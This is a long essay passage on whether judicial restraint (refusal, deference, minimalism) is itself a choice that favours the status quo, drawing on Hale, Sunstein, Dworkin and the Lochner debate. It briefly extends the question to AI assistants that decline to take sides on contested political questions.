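# Whether restraint is itself a substantive choice that favors the status quo

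## What restraint is and what it is accused of

Judicial restraint is the practice of judges holding back from overturning another public body's decision when they have the power to do so. Most of the literature concerns judicial review, a court's authority to declare a statute void because it conflicts with the constitution. The United States Supreme Court claimed that authority in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Its justices sit for life and don't answer to voters, and since the late nineteenth century a line of American judges and scholars has urged them to use the power sparingly. Carle (2024), in *The Failed Idea of Judicial Restraint*, follows that line from the law professor James Bradley Thayer through Justice Felix Frankfurter to the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel. All of them thought judges should hold back from interfering with democratic government, though how far and in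 which cases was always open to dispute.

Critics reply that holding back is also an act by the judge, and that it has consequences for other people. Officials who leave a controversy alone face the same criticism, and recently the makers of AI assistants that decline to take sides have faced it too.

Restraint is hard to define. Epstein and Landes (2012) report that the federal judge Richard Posner called it a "chameleon". Jeffrey Rosen, in The New Republic's *The Age of Mixed Results*, pointed out that judges have claimed restraint for deferring to legislatures, the text of the constitution, history and precedent, and that these can lead to very different results. A broad definition works best for weighing the critics' reply. Restraint here means declining to use a power to decide or to give a verdict, or using it as little as possible, for reasons other than the merits of the question.

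Under that definition, judges show restraint only if they have the power they decline to use. In The New York Review of Books in 1972, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed President Nixon's request that Congress take away the courts' power to order busing, the transport of pupils between schools to undo segregation. Judges who had lost that power would show no restraint by leaving segregated schools alone. The definition also depends on a judge's reasons. A judge who studies a statute and upholds it because she finds nothing wrong with it has ruled on the merits, though the result may look exactly like restraint from outside.

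### How a court can hold back

Suppose a state bans playing cards for money in private homes, and police fine a woman 500 dollars for a poker evening in her kitchen. She argues that the constitution protects what adults do at home with their own money, loses in the appeals court, and asks the country's highest court to hear her case. Most of the judges there privately think she is right.

The judges can refuse the case, which is a non-decision that leaves the question unanswered. The United States Supreme Court picks most of its own cases and can turn one away without giving reasons, which is called denying certiorari. Other doctrines also let judges avoid ruling on the merits. If the woman had sued before she was fined, they could have held that she lacked standing (no injury of her own to complain of) or that the dispute was not yet ripe. Bickel called such devices the "passive virtues".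 Devins (1999), in *The Democracy-Forcing Constitution*, explains that they are meant to put time between a law's passage and the court's judgment on it, so that the court avoids damaging fights with elected government. In the poker case, the fine and the ban both stand, but the next player can bring the same argument to the same court, which will not have ruled on it. The refusal preserves the appeals court's ruling, so if that court had struck the ban down, the same refusal would have left people free to play.

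Deference differs from refusal because the judges do rule, but they accept another body's judgment on the disputed point. They ask whether the legislature could reasonably have thought the ban constitutional, rather than whether it is. Michelman (2019), in *Political-Liberal Legitimacy and the Question of Judicial Restraint*, calls such a court "tolerant" because it upholds laws that it would itself have found incompatible with the constitution, so long as the opposite view is reasonably sustainable. The woman pays, the ban stands, and the ruling sets a precedent that lower courts will apply to every later player. A refusal would have been better for her on the legal record, since it would not have set that precedent.

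Judges can defer for different reasons. Dworkin distinguished the skeptic, who doubts that people have any moral rights against the state beyond those the law plainly grants, from the judge who believes in such rights but thinks elected bodies are responsible for deciding which ones to recognize. The federal judge Learned Hand was a skeptic, and for that reason he thought the Supreme Court was wrong to declare school segregation illegal. Both kinds of judge would uphold the poker ban, but only the skeptic could do so without thinking that the woman might have been denied a moral right.

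The judges' last way of holding back is minimalism, which means deciding a case on narrow grounds and with as little general theory as possible. Its best-known advocate, the law professor Cass Sunstein, argued in *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword* (1996) that offering the narrowest rationale that will support an outcome makes cases easier to decide and errors rarer and less serious. *Reckless Caution* (2010) quotes the usual formula, "saying no more than necessary to justify an outcome". Suppose the judges notice that officials fined the woman without a hearing. They annul her fine for that reason and do not say whether a state may forbid card games at home. She keeps her 500 dollars, but the ban remains in force and officials go on fining her neighbours after proper hearings.

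The Supreme Court did something close to this in the 1950s, when the secretary of state was refusing to let members of the Communist Party travel abroad. According to The New Republic's *Playing It Safe*, the justices held only that the secretary could not impose the ban on his own, and avoided the larger question of whether the Constitution allows the government to deny a passport to a Communist.

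A minimalist ruling can also go against the person who sues. If the woman had taken a cut of every pot, the judges might have upheld her fine on the ground that she was running a business, without ruling on friendly games. Minimalism limits how much a court says without settling who wins, and Sunstein's minimalists are willing to strike down some laws. He also distinguishes narrow rulings, which cover few cases beyond the one at hand, from shallow ones, which rest on little theory. A ruling can be one without being the other. His example of a narrow but deep decision is the one that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women, in which the Court condemned official stereotypes about the sexes in general terms but left single-sex education elsewhere undecided.

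Michelman adds a posture that fits none of these. A "weak-form" court gives its full answer on the constitution but accepts that other political bodies may reject it after due consideration. If such a court held the poker ban unconstitutional, the ban would fall unless the legislature reaffirmed it, so legislative inaction would favor the players.

Deference and minimalism can each claim to be the more modest course. In 1997 all nine justices agreed that the Constitution contains no open-ended right to a physician's help in suicide. Chief Justice Rehnquist and three others would have left the whole matter to the states. Justice O'Connor stressed that the Court had not decided whether a competent patient in great suffering, close to death, might have some such right. State bans stayed in force under either approach, but O'Connor's let a dying patient return to court with a better argument.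 Sunstein preferred her approach because it kept the hardest question open. Rosen objected that Rehnquist's would have taken judges out of the debate altogether and so left voters more room. Both men had a point, because Sunstein was looking at how much law the Court had settled and Rosen at how much power it had kept for itself.

### The accusation, taken apart

Critics usually reply that refusing to take sides is siding with the status quo. This objection combines three claims, which need different evidence.

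The choice claim is that restraint is itself a decision that needs reasons. In the poker case, the judges had the power to annul the fine. They could refuse the case, defer, rule narrowly or strike down the ban, and the woman could fairly ask them to explain whichever they chose. The choice claim alone does not show whom their decision helps.

The direction claim is that the effects of restraint systematically favor the status quo. "Status quo" can mean either the incumbent decision or the social status quo. The incumbent decision is the most recent decision by another body, which stands if the restrained body does nothing. The social status quo is the long-standing distribution of rights, power and goods in a society, regardless of the latest law. Suppose people in this state had played cards for money at home for two hundred years, and the legislature banned it last spring. Judges who defer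 then protect the incumbent decision and help to end an old custom. The choice claim holds, since they could have done otherwise, but if "status quo" means the social one, this case is evidence against the direction claim.

Refuting a claim about what happens systematically requires the record of many courts over many years, not a single case.

The recent ban also shows why the parties will disagree about who is acting and who is leaving things alone. The answer depends on the baseline, the state of affairs against which something counts as action, inaction or neutrality. A lawyer for the state takes the current statute as the baseline, so she sees a ruling that strikes down the ban as the intervention. The woman in the kitchen takes the two centuries of poker before the ban as the baseline, so she thinks the legislature intervened and the judges would only be restoring the earlier situation.

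A court's inaction can also favor the status quo without being a choice. If a backlog delays the woman's appeal for six years, the ban stays in force during that time even though no judge has decided to hold back.

The endorsement claim is that whoever holds back approves of what continues, or shares responsibility for it. If the ban is instead a century old, and the judges have deferred to a hundred laws like it, each time leaving the old arrangement in place, then the direction claim looks true of that court. Yet the judge who writes the opinion may say that the ban is foolish and that she would vote to repeal it if she were a legislator. That makes clear that she does not approve of the ban, but it leaves open whether she shares responsibility for its continuing, because she could have spared the woman the fine and did not.

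Political philosophers draw a related distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it does not set out to favor any view of how to live, and neutral in effect if its conduct leaves all such views equally well off. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that John Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". The direction claim concerns effects, so a judge cannot rebut it by saying she meant to favor nobody. Showing that the effect is lopsided also does not prove that the judge approved of it.

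Judges can also claim restraint when they approve of a law. A judge who likes the poker ban on its merits may uphold it and call her vote deference. Her vote is not restraint by the definition above, though people outside her chambers may be unable to tell.

### Why the question now reaches AI assistants

People ask AI assistants contested questions, and developers often train or instruct the assistants to withhold a verdict. Abstention means that an AI system declines to give its own view, either by refusing to answer or by describing several sides without judging them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes three techniques that amount to abstention. If asked whether a state should ban poker at home, an assistant might refuse to answer. It might instead offer a related fact, such as the size of the fine, which the paper calls avoidance.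 Or it might lay out every reasonable view, which the paper calls reasonable pluralism, after Rawls.

Which of these a developer picks matters partly because a developer's rule shapes the replies that a great many users get to the same question, whereas a judge's silence disposes of one dispute at a time. Fisher and colleagues also cite studies in which talking with a politically slanted model shifted users' opinions, which gives developers a motive for caution. *Embracing Contradiction* and similar work treat neutrality as something a system can only approximate. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defends the attempt on the ground that having some widely used and broadly trusted models is an essential public good. It applies neutrality to questions such as whether to favor carbon taxes, but not to questions of fact such as whether the climate is changing.

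The comparison with courts is limited because an assistant that abstains leaves opinions and habits in place, either what the user already believed or what most people around her believe. It does not uphold or overturn a fine. The endorsement claim still has a counterpart for assistants. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that the current share is 30 percent. The reply is true and takes no side, but the user may well read it as a recommendation.

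### Who stands where

Dworkin and Posner both press the choice claim against judges, while a reply to Posner in Law & Liberty defends restraint as largely passive, with the judge "deciding not to decide". Fisher and colleagues make the direction claim in general terms, arguing that taking no position favors the stronger side. Dworkin was more guarded and observed that restraint would not always produce results that please conservatives. The most famous advocate of the endorsement claim is the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu, who came from outside the law. Frankfurter, one of its firmest opponents, insisted that a judge may uphold a law he thinks unwise. Bickel and Sunstein defend leaving questions open for the sake of democracy. Devins agrees up to a point but thinks the Court should not put off the basic questions forever. Carle objects instead that justices invoke restraint now and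 then, when it produces the result they already wanted.

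## The argument that leaving things alone is a decision

The fullest case for the choice claim began as a dispute about economics. In 1921 the economist Thomas Nixon Carver described a government that would enforce contracts, prevent deception, run lighthouses, regulate monopoly prices and otherwise leave people mostly free to bargain as they liked. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the law professor Robert Hale (1923) replied that this government would use force all the time, even though it seemed to force hardly anyone to do anything. Hale argued that Carver had missed this because the force took the form of property law.

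Hale argued that when officials protect a property right, they leave the owner alone and also stop everyone else from touching the property, even peacefully. The owner can lift that ban for anyone she likes, and she can charge for doing so. His example was a bag of peanuts, which a buyer may legally eat once he has paid five cents.

Hale used the example of a worker with no money or property. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else, which in practice is all the food there is. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines. His only legal way to eat is to work for someone on terms the employer accepts. In Hale's words, property law "coerces people into working for factory owners". Workers push back by threatening to withhold their labor, and customers by keeping their money. Hale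 described income as the price people pay one another for not using such weapons.

On this account, a legislature that declines to pass a wage law still shapes the bargain between worker and employer. It keeps rules that help determine how badly each side needs the other, and its police will enforce them. Hale thought that giving control of the factory to a union or to public officials would transfer the power to constrain to different people without increasing or reducing the constraint.

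The argument works best where officials enforce the arrangement. A habit of playing cards on Fridays can last for centuries without police enforcing it, and a government doesn't maintain the habit just by not abolishing it. The poker fine from the previous section is different, because if the judges refuse to hear the case, the state collects 500 dollars.

### Lochner and the neutral starting point

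New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty a week. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts how the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The majority held that the limit violated liberty of contract, which the justices found in the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause.

For most of the century after *Lochner v. New York*, lawyers took the case as proof that judges should hold back, as Justice Holmes had urged in dissent. Friedman (2001), in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty, Part Three*, notes that they turned its name into a verb. A judge "Lochnerizes" when she substitutes her own idea of good policy for the legislature's.

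According to Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein's 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy* argued that the Court's main error was treating the market as part of nature, rather than activism. The market was shaped by the common law, the rules on property, contract and injury that judges developed case by case. The justices measured statutes against this supposedly natural order, so redistributive laws looked like interference.

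Sunstein built this into a general theory in *The Partial Constitution* (1993), which the law professor Gregory Maggs describes in a review of the same title. The theory starts from a duty of impartiality. Sunstein thinks the Constitution forbids government from giving resources to one group rather than another solely because the first group had the political power to get them. He finds this duty in the founding debates and in several clauses, such as the one that lets government take property only for public use.

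A judge who enforces this duty needs a baseline to tell favoritism from fair treatment. Sunstein argues that the Court used the existing distribution of wealth and opportunity, treating officials as impartial when they left it alone and suspecting them when they altered it. He calls this "status quo neutrality". Against that baseline, the sixty-hour limit looks like a transfer from employers to bakers, made because the bakers had influence in the legislature.

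But the employers' position before 1895 also came from law, as Hale had shown. Respecting the existing distribution is neutral, Sunstein writes, "only if existing distributions are themselves neutral". A judge therefore can't call the older rules neutral just because they came first, and has to explain why they should be the starting point.

If the *Lochner* justices went wrong by treating the old rules as if nobody had chosen them, a court that shows restraint and upholds a law can make the same error. One of Sunstein's modern examples is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court upheld a government rule that barred clinics with certain federal funds from advising patients about abortion.

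Maggs doubts that the Court has favored the status quo as much as Sunstein supposes. In the second half of the twentieth century it changed police practices, ordered busing and struck down long-standing laws on matters from loitering to abortion. This record counts against the claim that restraint favors the status quo, but not against the claim that restraint is a choice, since a court that often changes things still decides when not to. Maggs also thinks the theory could backfire, because reformers would also have to meet Sunstein's demand for public-spirited reasons, which might stop more changes than it allowed.

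### What the justices of 1905 believed

Bernstein calls the historical part of Sunstein's argument "demonstrably incorrect". He denies that the *Lochner*-era justices saw the common law as part of nature or set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth. He also rejects Sunstein's claim that the Court gave up *Lochner* because it came to see government inaction as the wrong baseline. The dispute mattered to more than historians because, by Bernstein's count, four sitting justices had accepted Sunstein's version.

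Some of the record supports Bernstein. Friedman cites historians who found that courts upheld more regulatory statutes and labor laws than they overturned in the first thirty years of the century. This suggests that judges were not determined to protect the existing distribution, though a simple count gives a minor safety rule the same weight as a minimum wage.

*Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld a law requiring racial segregation on trains, is also awkward for Sunstein, who saw an "extremely close link" between it and *Lochner*. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, discussing a later book by Bernstein, calls the link nonsensical because the segregation law was an attack on private property rights. Justices who measured every statute against common-law property would have had a reason to strike it down. Sunstein could answer that the justices in *Plessy* treated racial custom,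 rather than common-law property, as natural, but then "status quo" would mean different things in the two cases.

In his *Reply* (2003), Sunstein granted that *Lochner's Legacy* "was not a work of legal history" and praised Bernstein's article as a valuable addition. The Court of that era had limited the police power, a state's general authority to regulate for the public good, so sharply that it did not cover minimum wages or maximum hours. Sunstein still maintained that these limits were closely connected with the Court's use of common-law baselines. This claim is more modest than his 1987 one because it concerns how the justices used the common law, not whether they thought it natural.

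The concession weakens Sunstein's historical account more than his logic. Hale's worker is just as hungry even if the justices knew that judges had made the common law, but Sunstein loses his best-known example of judges who overlooked the point.

Friedman's account supports the choice claim even if Bernstein is right. Revisionist historians defend the *Lochner*-era judges by arguing that they followed established doctrine. Friedman shows that many people at the time condemned them anyway, for class bias and for inventing rights. He concludes that decisions need both a sound basis in law and social legitimacy, meaning wide acceptance that they are right for their time. The more faithfully the judges followed inherited rules, the clearer it is that the public held them answerable for doing so.

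### Whether a government can merely omit

Many people think that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, but Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that this doesn't hold for governments, because a government always has to choose among policies for regulating other people. If it did hold, an official who left things alone would start with an excuse. Their simplest example is a homeowner who sues a factory over air pollution. If the court does not rule for her, it has in effect given the factory a property right to go on polluting.

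They then take the argument much further and apply it to the death penalty. Suppose a state can choose between two packages of measures against murder. Package A contains prison, life without parole and programs to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. For the sake of argument, they accept a study's estimate that each execution prevents eighteen murders on average. A state that stays with Package A, even just by leaving old statutes in force, has then chosen the package under which more people die. They conclude that on those facts the state may be morally obliged to execute.

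An obvious reply is that a state intends the deaths of the people it executes but not the murders it fails to deter. Sunstein and Vermeule compare a state that deters too little to regulators who reject a car-safety rule that would save many lives. Those regulators don't intend any particular death either, but few of us would excuse them for that reason.

Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, rejects Sunstein and Vermeule's conclusion. She considers the deterrence studies highly suspect, but her main objection is moral. She accepts that governments have special duties, but argues that failing to deter a murder is still not equivalent to carrying out an execution, which is a purposeful killing. Another reply, *Killing in Good Conscience*, warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would also justify other injustices by the state.

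Steiker can agree that a state without the death penalty has chosen not to have it. She disputes how much blame the state deserves for that choice. If she is right, not having the death penalty can be a choice even though the government bears far less guilt for the murders than the murderers do.

A government inevitably has some policy on murder, but a single judge can say that the legislature should choose the policy. That is often a good reason for restraint, but she still has to give it, because her ruling determines whether the factory keeps emitting smoke.

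### Testing the case for keeping things as they are

A sensible defender of existing arrangements can admit that keeping them is a choice and then justify it. People have made plans around the current rules, changing the rules costs money, and a rule that has lasted may have lasted because it works. But people also cling to what they have for no good reason, and it is hard for them to tell when they are doing so.

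*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, and most preferred the one they already had. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8 percent wanted the reliable kind.

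Their reversal test is a way to catch this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to move some quantity in one direction and also bad to move it in the other, she needs to explain why the present value happens to be better than the values on either side. Few values are, so without an explanation we have grounds to suspect bias.

Bostrom and Ord were writing about enhancing human intelligence, but their argument applies equally well to bakers' hours. Suppose a state limits bakers to sixty hours a week, and an opponent of lowering the limit to fifty-five says the cut would do harm. If he also says that raising the limit to sixty-five would be worse still, he has to explain why sixty is better than either.

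The opponent might point to the cost of the change. In a made-up example, the shorter week improves bakers' health by an amount worth 3 million dollars a year and costs 2 million in lost output, a net gain of 1 million a year. Bakeries must also spend 4 million once to rewrite contracts and rearrange shifts. The change pays for itself after four years and leaves the state 6 million ahead after ten. Over those ten years, the opponent is right only if the one-off cost is above 10 million, and he could be right without claiming that sixty hours is the best number. Bostrom and Ord likewise accept that the metric system may be better than American measures and still not be worth the cost of switching for the United States.

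People's reliance on existing rules should count in deciding whether to change them. An owner who bought a bakery expecting sixty-hour weeks loses something real if the hours are cut, and Hale agreed that a person who paid full price for a right has a stronger claim to sympathy than one who got it for nothing. But he noticed that the law leaves other expectations unprotected, including those of people who hold ordinary jobs or who acquired a skill at great expense. If the owner's plans count, the bakers' plans should too.

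The opponent could appeal to risk instead. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the shorter week drives bakeries out of the state and costs 6 million a year, and otherwise it gains the expected 1 million. The average result is a loss of 0.4 million a year (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6), so he should keep sixty hours. But Bostrom and Ord insist on counting good surprises as well. If there is also a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 million, which leaves three in five for the ordinary result, the average becomes a gain of 0.4 million, so uncertainty alone doesn't favor either side.

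A defender of the sixty-hour limit might argue that its survival is evidence that it is right. Bostrom and Ord accept a version of this argument for the ratio of heart size to body size in humans, because evolution would have eliminated worse ratios and the heart's job has hardly changed. They reject it where conditions have changed, or where the traits that survived are not the ones that make lives go well. By that standard, the limit gains support if the state tried fifty-five and sixty-five hours and then returned to sixty. Its age alone adds very little support, since a rule can also last because the people who profit from it can block its repeal.

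Bostrom and Ord have a second thought experiment, in which doing nothing changes things. A poison in the water supply makes everyone slightly less intelligent, and doctors offset the damage exactly with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison is about to clear. If nobody acts, people will become more intelligent than they have ever been, and keeping intelligence where it is will require poisoning the water again. Hardly anyone would do that, which suggests the old level had no special merit. The difficulty of change can't justify keeping that level either, because in this case keeping it takes effort.

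The reversal test works better for quantities than for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state may ban poker at home. It also reveals no bias toward the current number in a judge who defers because she thinks the legislature should choose it, since she would uphold fifty-five or sixty-five as readily as sixty. Her restraint rests on a view about who should decide, and that view needs its own defense.

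### Sunstein the minimalist

Sunstein's later advocacy of minimalism seems strange after *The Partial Constitution*, because narrow rulings usually leave most existing law unchanged. Fleming (2008), in *The Odyssey of Cass Sunstein*, mocks the shift as the "incredible shrinking constitutional theory". He thinks Sunstein moved from a theory of improving democratic deliberation to one that largely lets the political process continue as it is.

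The two positions are consistent in principle. *The Partial Constitution* is mostly about what government as a whole may change and must justify, and as Fleming acknowledges, it already left part of that work to legislatures and executives. Minimalism is advice to courts. Sunstein also accepts that minimalism is itself a choice and not the neutral option. He concedes that the Constitution does not settle which theory of judging to use, and that each theory needs "some account that is supplied by the interpreter".

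He says minimalism is best where the democratic process is "good but not great" and where judges do badly when they strike out on their own but well when they build modestly on precedent. Fleming rightly objects that a judge has to settle some very ambitious questions before she can know she is in that situation.

Precedents pose a harder problem. A judge who builds modestly on earlier decisions takes them as her baseline. If they treat the old distribution as neutral, as Sunstein said in 1993 that many do, each careful decision extends the mistake slightly. A minimalist can avoid this only by asking whether she should build on those precedents, which requires more theory than minimalists recommend.

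### What it takes to justify a baseline

Hale illustrated the error of looking at only one side of a transaction with a streetcar conductor who hands one passenger $4.95 and another five cents. This looks outrageous until we learn that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Hale was criticizing people who judge a tax by how much it takes from each person and ignore how much the law had helped each person get an income. Judges who look only at what the newest statute takes away, and ignore what the older rules gave, make the same error.

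Once we look at both sides, the change may turn out to be correct. Hale wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He accepted that some unequal incomes encourage production that benefits everybody, and that abolishing others might cause serious disruption. People who quote him today are often less careful. *Are Markets Coercive?* argues that both progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives use his argument to indict capitalism, and disputes that use.

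Hale's premises don't support their conclusion. Property law coerces, but so would any set of rules that replaced it, so we can't use the presence of coercion to decide which set is better. An employer's bargaining position in 1905 may have been fair or unfair. A judge who takes that position as her baseline owes the bakers a reason for it. To find one, she would have to look at evidence such as how the long hours affected their health and what a shorter week would have cost.

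## Dworkin's argument from integrity against judicial minimalism

Judges who take an old rule as their baseline owe people a reason for it, and so do judges who make a policy of saying as little as possible. Ronald Dworkin demanded such a reason from defenders of restraint from 1972 onward, and later from Sunstein for his minimalism. He argued that a judge can't choose restraint without a theory of rights and democracy, and that she can't know in advance how much theory a case will require. He also argued that when she delays a right she believes in, or gives thin reasons for a ruling, other people bear the consequences of her modesty. Sunstein answered each argument, though he largely agreed about the need for a theory.

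### Law as integrity

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin held that judges should decide cases by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole, a view he called law as integrity. The philosopher David Brink, in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), explains this view through Dworkin's image of a chain novel, in which each author adds a chapter to a book that others began. Each author must respect the inherited plot and characters while trying to make the whole book as good as it can be within those limits.

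The judges in the poker case would therefore look for a principle behind their court's earlier decisions about private life. "The state may not regulate what adults do at home" would help the woman, but it fits badly, because courts have long let states punish people for keeping drugs in their kitchens. "The state may not intrude on the most personal choices" fits better, since it explains rulings such as the one protecting a right to live with relatives. Whether playing cards for money is such a choice depends on why those choices deserve protection, which is a moral question that the earlier decisions don't settle.

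The interpretation that best fits precedent may not be the one with the best moral justification. Brink's example is school segregation in 1954. The precedents since *Plessy* fitted the view that equal protection allows separate schools of comparable quality. The rival view, that separating children by race is itself a form of disrespect, fitted those precedents less well but was much easier to defend morally. Integrity allows a judge to choose the rival view. Brink notes that Dworkin was never very clear about how to weigh fit against justification, so two judges who follow him could disagree about how far to depart from precedent.

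### Why restraint needs a theory behind it

Dworkin's essay "Constitutional Cases" appeared in The New York Review of Books in 1972 and later in his book *Taking Rights Seriously*. The Supreme Court had recently struck down a North Carolina statute that tried to stop courts from ordering busing. Critics said the justices had made law. Dworkin answered that they would have made law just as much by upholding the statute, because that would have set a precedent that equal protection doesn't reach that far.

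A judge who wants to hold back therefore needs a reason. Dworkin thought she had to either be a skeptic about moral rights or believe that other institutions should decide them. He thought very few American politicians could be skeptics, because a skeptic would have to believe that talk of right and wrong makes no sense, that only the general interest matters, or that a person's interests can't conflict with the community's.

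The appeal to other institutions looks easier because many people think voters should settle basic questions in a democracy, a view that assumes democracy simply means majority rule. In his 2009 review of Sunstein's *A Constitution of Many Minds* for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin instead described democracy as a partnership in self-government, in which majority rule is fair only if the law protects every citizen's basic rights. On that view, a judge who enforces such a right is protecting democracy. A defender of restraint can reject this conception, but must then argue for another.

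In "The Forum of Principle" (1981), Dworkin examined two proposals for sparing judges arguments about political morality. Originalists wanted judges to follow the framers' intentions. But the framers had a general aim, such as forbidding cruel punishments, as well as particular beliefs about which punishments were cruel, and a judge can't learn from historical research which of these to follow. The law professor John Hart Ely wanted judges only to keep the democratic process working properly, which requires them to decide what a proper process is. *Law's Empire* made a similar case against what Dworkin called passivism, the view that judges should leave other officials' decisions alone unless the constitution plainly forbids them. He argued that a passivist has to interpret the constitution before he can say that it gives those officials final authority. Dworkin didn't recommend activism,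 since a judge guided by integrity will sometimes conclude that the constitution leaves a question to the legislature.

Sunstein, the best-known defender of minimalism, agrees with Dworkin, its best-known critic, that minimalism is itself a choice. In *Virtues and Verdicts*, his *New Republic* review of Dworkin's *Justice in Robes*, Sunstein also agreed that any such choice has to be defended on moral or political grounds.

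Dworkin concluded that judges should reason from large moral principles. Sunstein replies that a judge can have good moral reasons for avoiding moral theory in her cases, most obviously that she is bad at it. Dworkin's two grounds for restraint, skepticism about rights and deference to legislators, don't cover this judge. She believes people have rights and may not think legislators have any special claim to define them, but she distrusts her own judgment. In *Earl Warren Is Dead*, published in The New Republic, Sunstein reads Learned Hand this way, as a man who doubted judges more than he doubted morality. Dworkin can insist that such a judge defend her self-distrust, but showing that it needs a defense doesn't rule it out.

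### How far a case can push a judge

Advice to use as little theory as possible helps only if judges can tell how little a case needs. Dworkin argued in "In Praise of Theory" (1997) that they cannot. His main example there is a drug case. According to a 2006 essay on his work in The New York Review of Books, women took the drug during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage, and several companies kept selling it after it became clear that it could cause cancer. No woman could prove which company had made the pills that harmed her.

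Someone who sues for an injury normally has to prove that the defendant caused it, and under that rule none of the companies would have had to pay. The California courts instead made each company pay in proportion to its share of the market. If a woman's injuries came to $1 million and a company had sold 30 percent of the drug, it would owe her $300,000, even though nobody had shown that she took any of its pills.

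A judge might start this case expecting to apply the normal rule. The companies' defense forces her to ask why the law requires proof of causation, and whether the law also contains a principle that people who profit from a risky business should bear some of its costs. Dworkin called this move from a particular case toward more general principles justificatory ascent. He thought nobody could say beforehand how far a judge would have to ascend, because that depends on which settled assumptions the parties challenge.

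A judge who reasons by analogy still needs a principle for deciding which similarities matter. As Sunstein reports in The New Republic, Dworkin pointed out that an early abortion is in some ways like infanticide, in others like having an appendix out, and in others like destroying a work of art.

Dworkin gave the job of working out a complete theory to an imaginary judge called Hercules. He didn't expect it of real judges, and he accepted that ordinary legal common sense is enough for most cases. Sunstein wants judges to rise to "the lowest necessary level of abstraction", as he put it in The New Republic. These positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, and the remaining disagreement is about the word "necessary". Sunstein thinks judges need more theory when they can't otherwise reach a decision, while Dworkin thinks they also need it when they have reached one but can't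 show that it is right. Dworkin's drug case is a good argument against any fixed limit on theory, which Sunstein doesn't propose.

### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein's main alternative to justificatory ascent is the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and on a fairly modest reason for it without agreeing on any deeper principle (Sunstein 1995, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*). If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) gives the example of laws that protect endangered species. One person who believes we have duties to nature, another who cares about ecological stability, and a third who hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine can all support the same statute.

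He thinks such agreements suit courts because judges sit in groups, have many cases and little time, and disagree about basic values as much as other people do. He also sees them as a form of respect. In his view, if a court can decide a dispute without telling some citizens that their deepest beliefs are wrong, it should usually do so.

In *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror*, the law professor Michael Dorf argues that Sunstein never claimed thin reasons were better than deep ones, only that people often can't agree on the deep ones. Dorf thinks many of Sunstein's critics missed this point. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, decides alone, but a justice on a nine-member court needs four colleagues to agree.

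The drug case can test both positions. Suppose one judge favors dividing damages by market share because companies that profit from a risk should pay for the harm it does. Her colleague favors it because a company's share is the best available estimate of how much of the harm it caused. They can sign the same opinion without resolving their disagreement. Then another woman sues, and one company proves that it never sold a pill in the city where she lived. The first judge would still make it pay, but her colleague would not. Their earlier opinion doesn't settle the question, so they now need to discuss what the payments are for. Sunstein is right that they could decide the original case without this discussion and might never have needed it, but Dworkin is right that their agreement left the companies and the women unsure of their legal position.

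People who put theory aside still need a starting point, and they often use past practice. Sunstein opens his lectures with a remark by Justice Stephen Breyer, who had helped write the federal sentencing guidelines, about why the Sentencing Commission relied on history instead of ranking crimes rationally. "We couldn't," Breyer said, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. The commissioners got guidelines they could all accept, with past sentences as the baseline. This is some evidence for the direction claim, since a group can end up favoring existing practice even if no member thinks it is best.

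### Whether tradition knows better

Perhaps existing practice deserves that treatment because it reflects the judgment of so many people. Sunstein explored this idea in *A Constitution of Many Minds*, using a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Condorcet proved that if the members of a group answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chances improve as the group grows.

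If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of nine people is right about 73 percent of the time and a majority vote of 101 people about 98 percent of the time. Nine justices should then be slow to favor their own opinion over that of several generations of citizens. But this reason for deference holds only if each person is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of nine is right about 27 percent of the time and the majority of 101 about 2 percent.

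In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin denied that we have any reason to think people are more than 50 percent likely to be right about controversial moral questions. Witnesses who name the color of a getaway car are probably right, because they saw it and their eyes work. He found nothing similar in how people form moral convictions, and he thought history hardly suggested that most people get such questions right. Sunstein had already excluded traditions shaped by bias or a herd instinct. That exclusion could cover many traditions, since a practice that ten generations copied from their parents may reflect the independent judgment of only one generation.

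Dworkin's objection weakens the case for deferring to tradition, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust judges. If ordinary people have no special access to moral truth, the nine lawyers on the Supreme Court don't either. Dworkin responded by asking which group of politicians or citizens would do better. Years earlier, in The New Republic, Sunstein had complained that Dworkin's evidence for the superior moral judgment of courts was "anecdotal and very thin", and Dworkin's attack on Condorcet added no further evidence.

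### What delay costs

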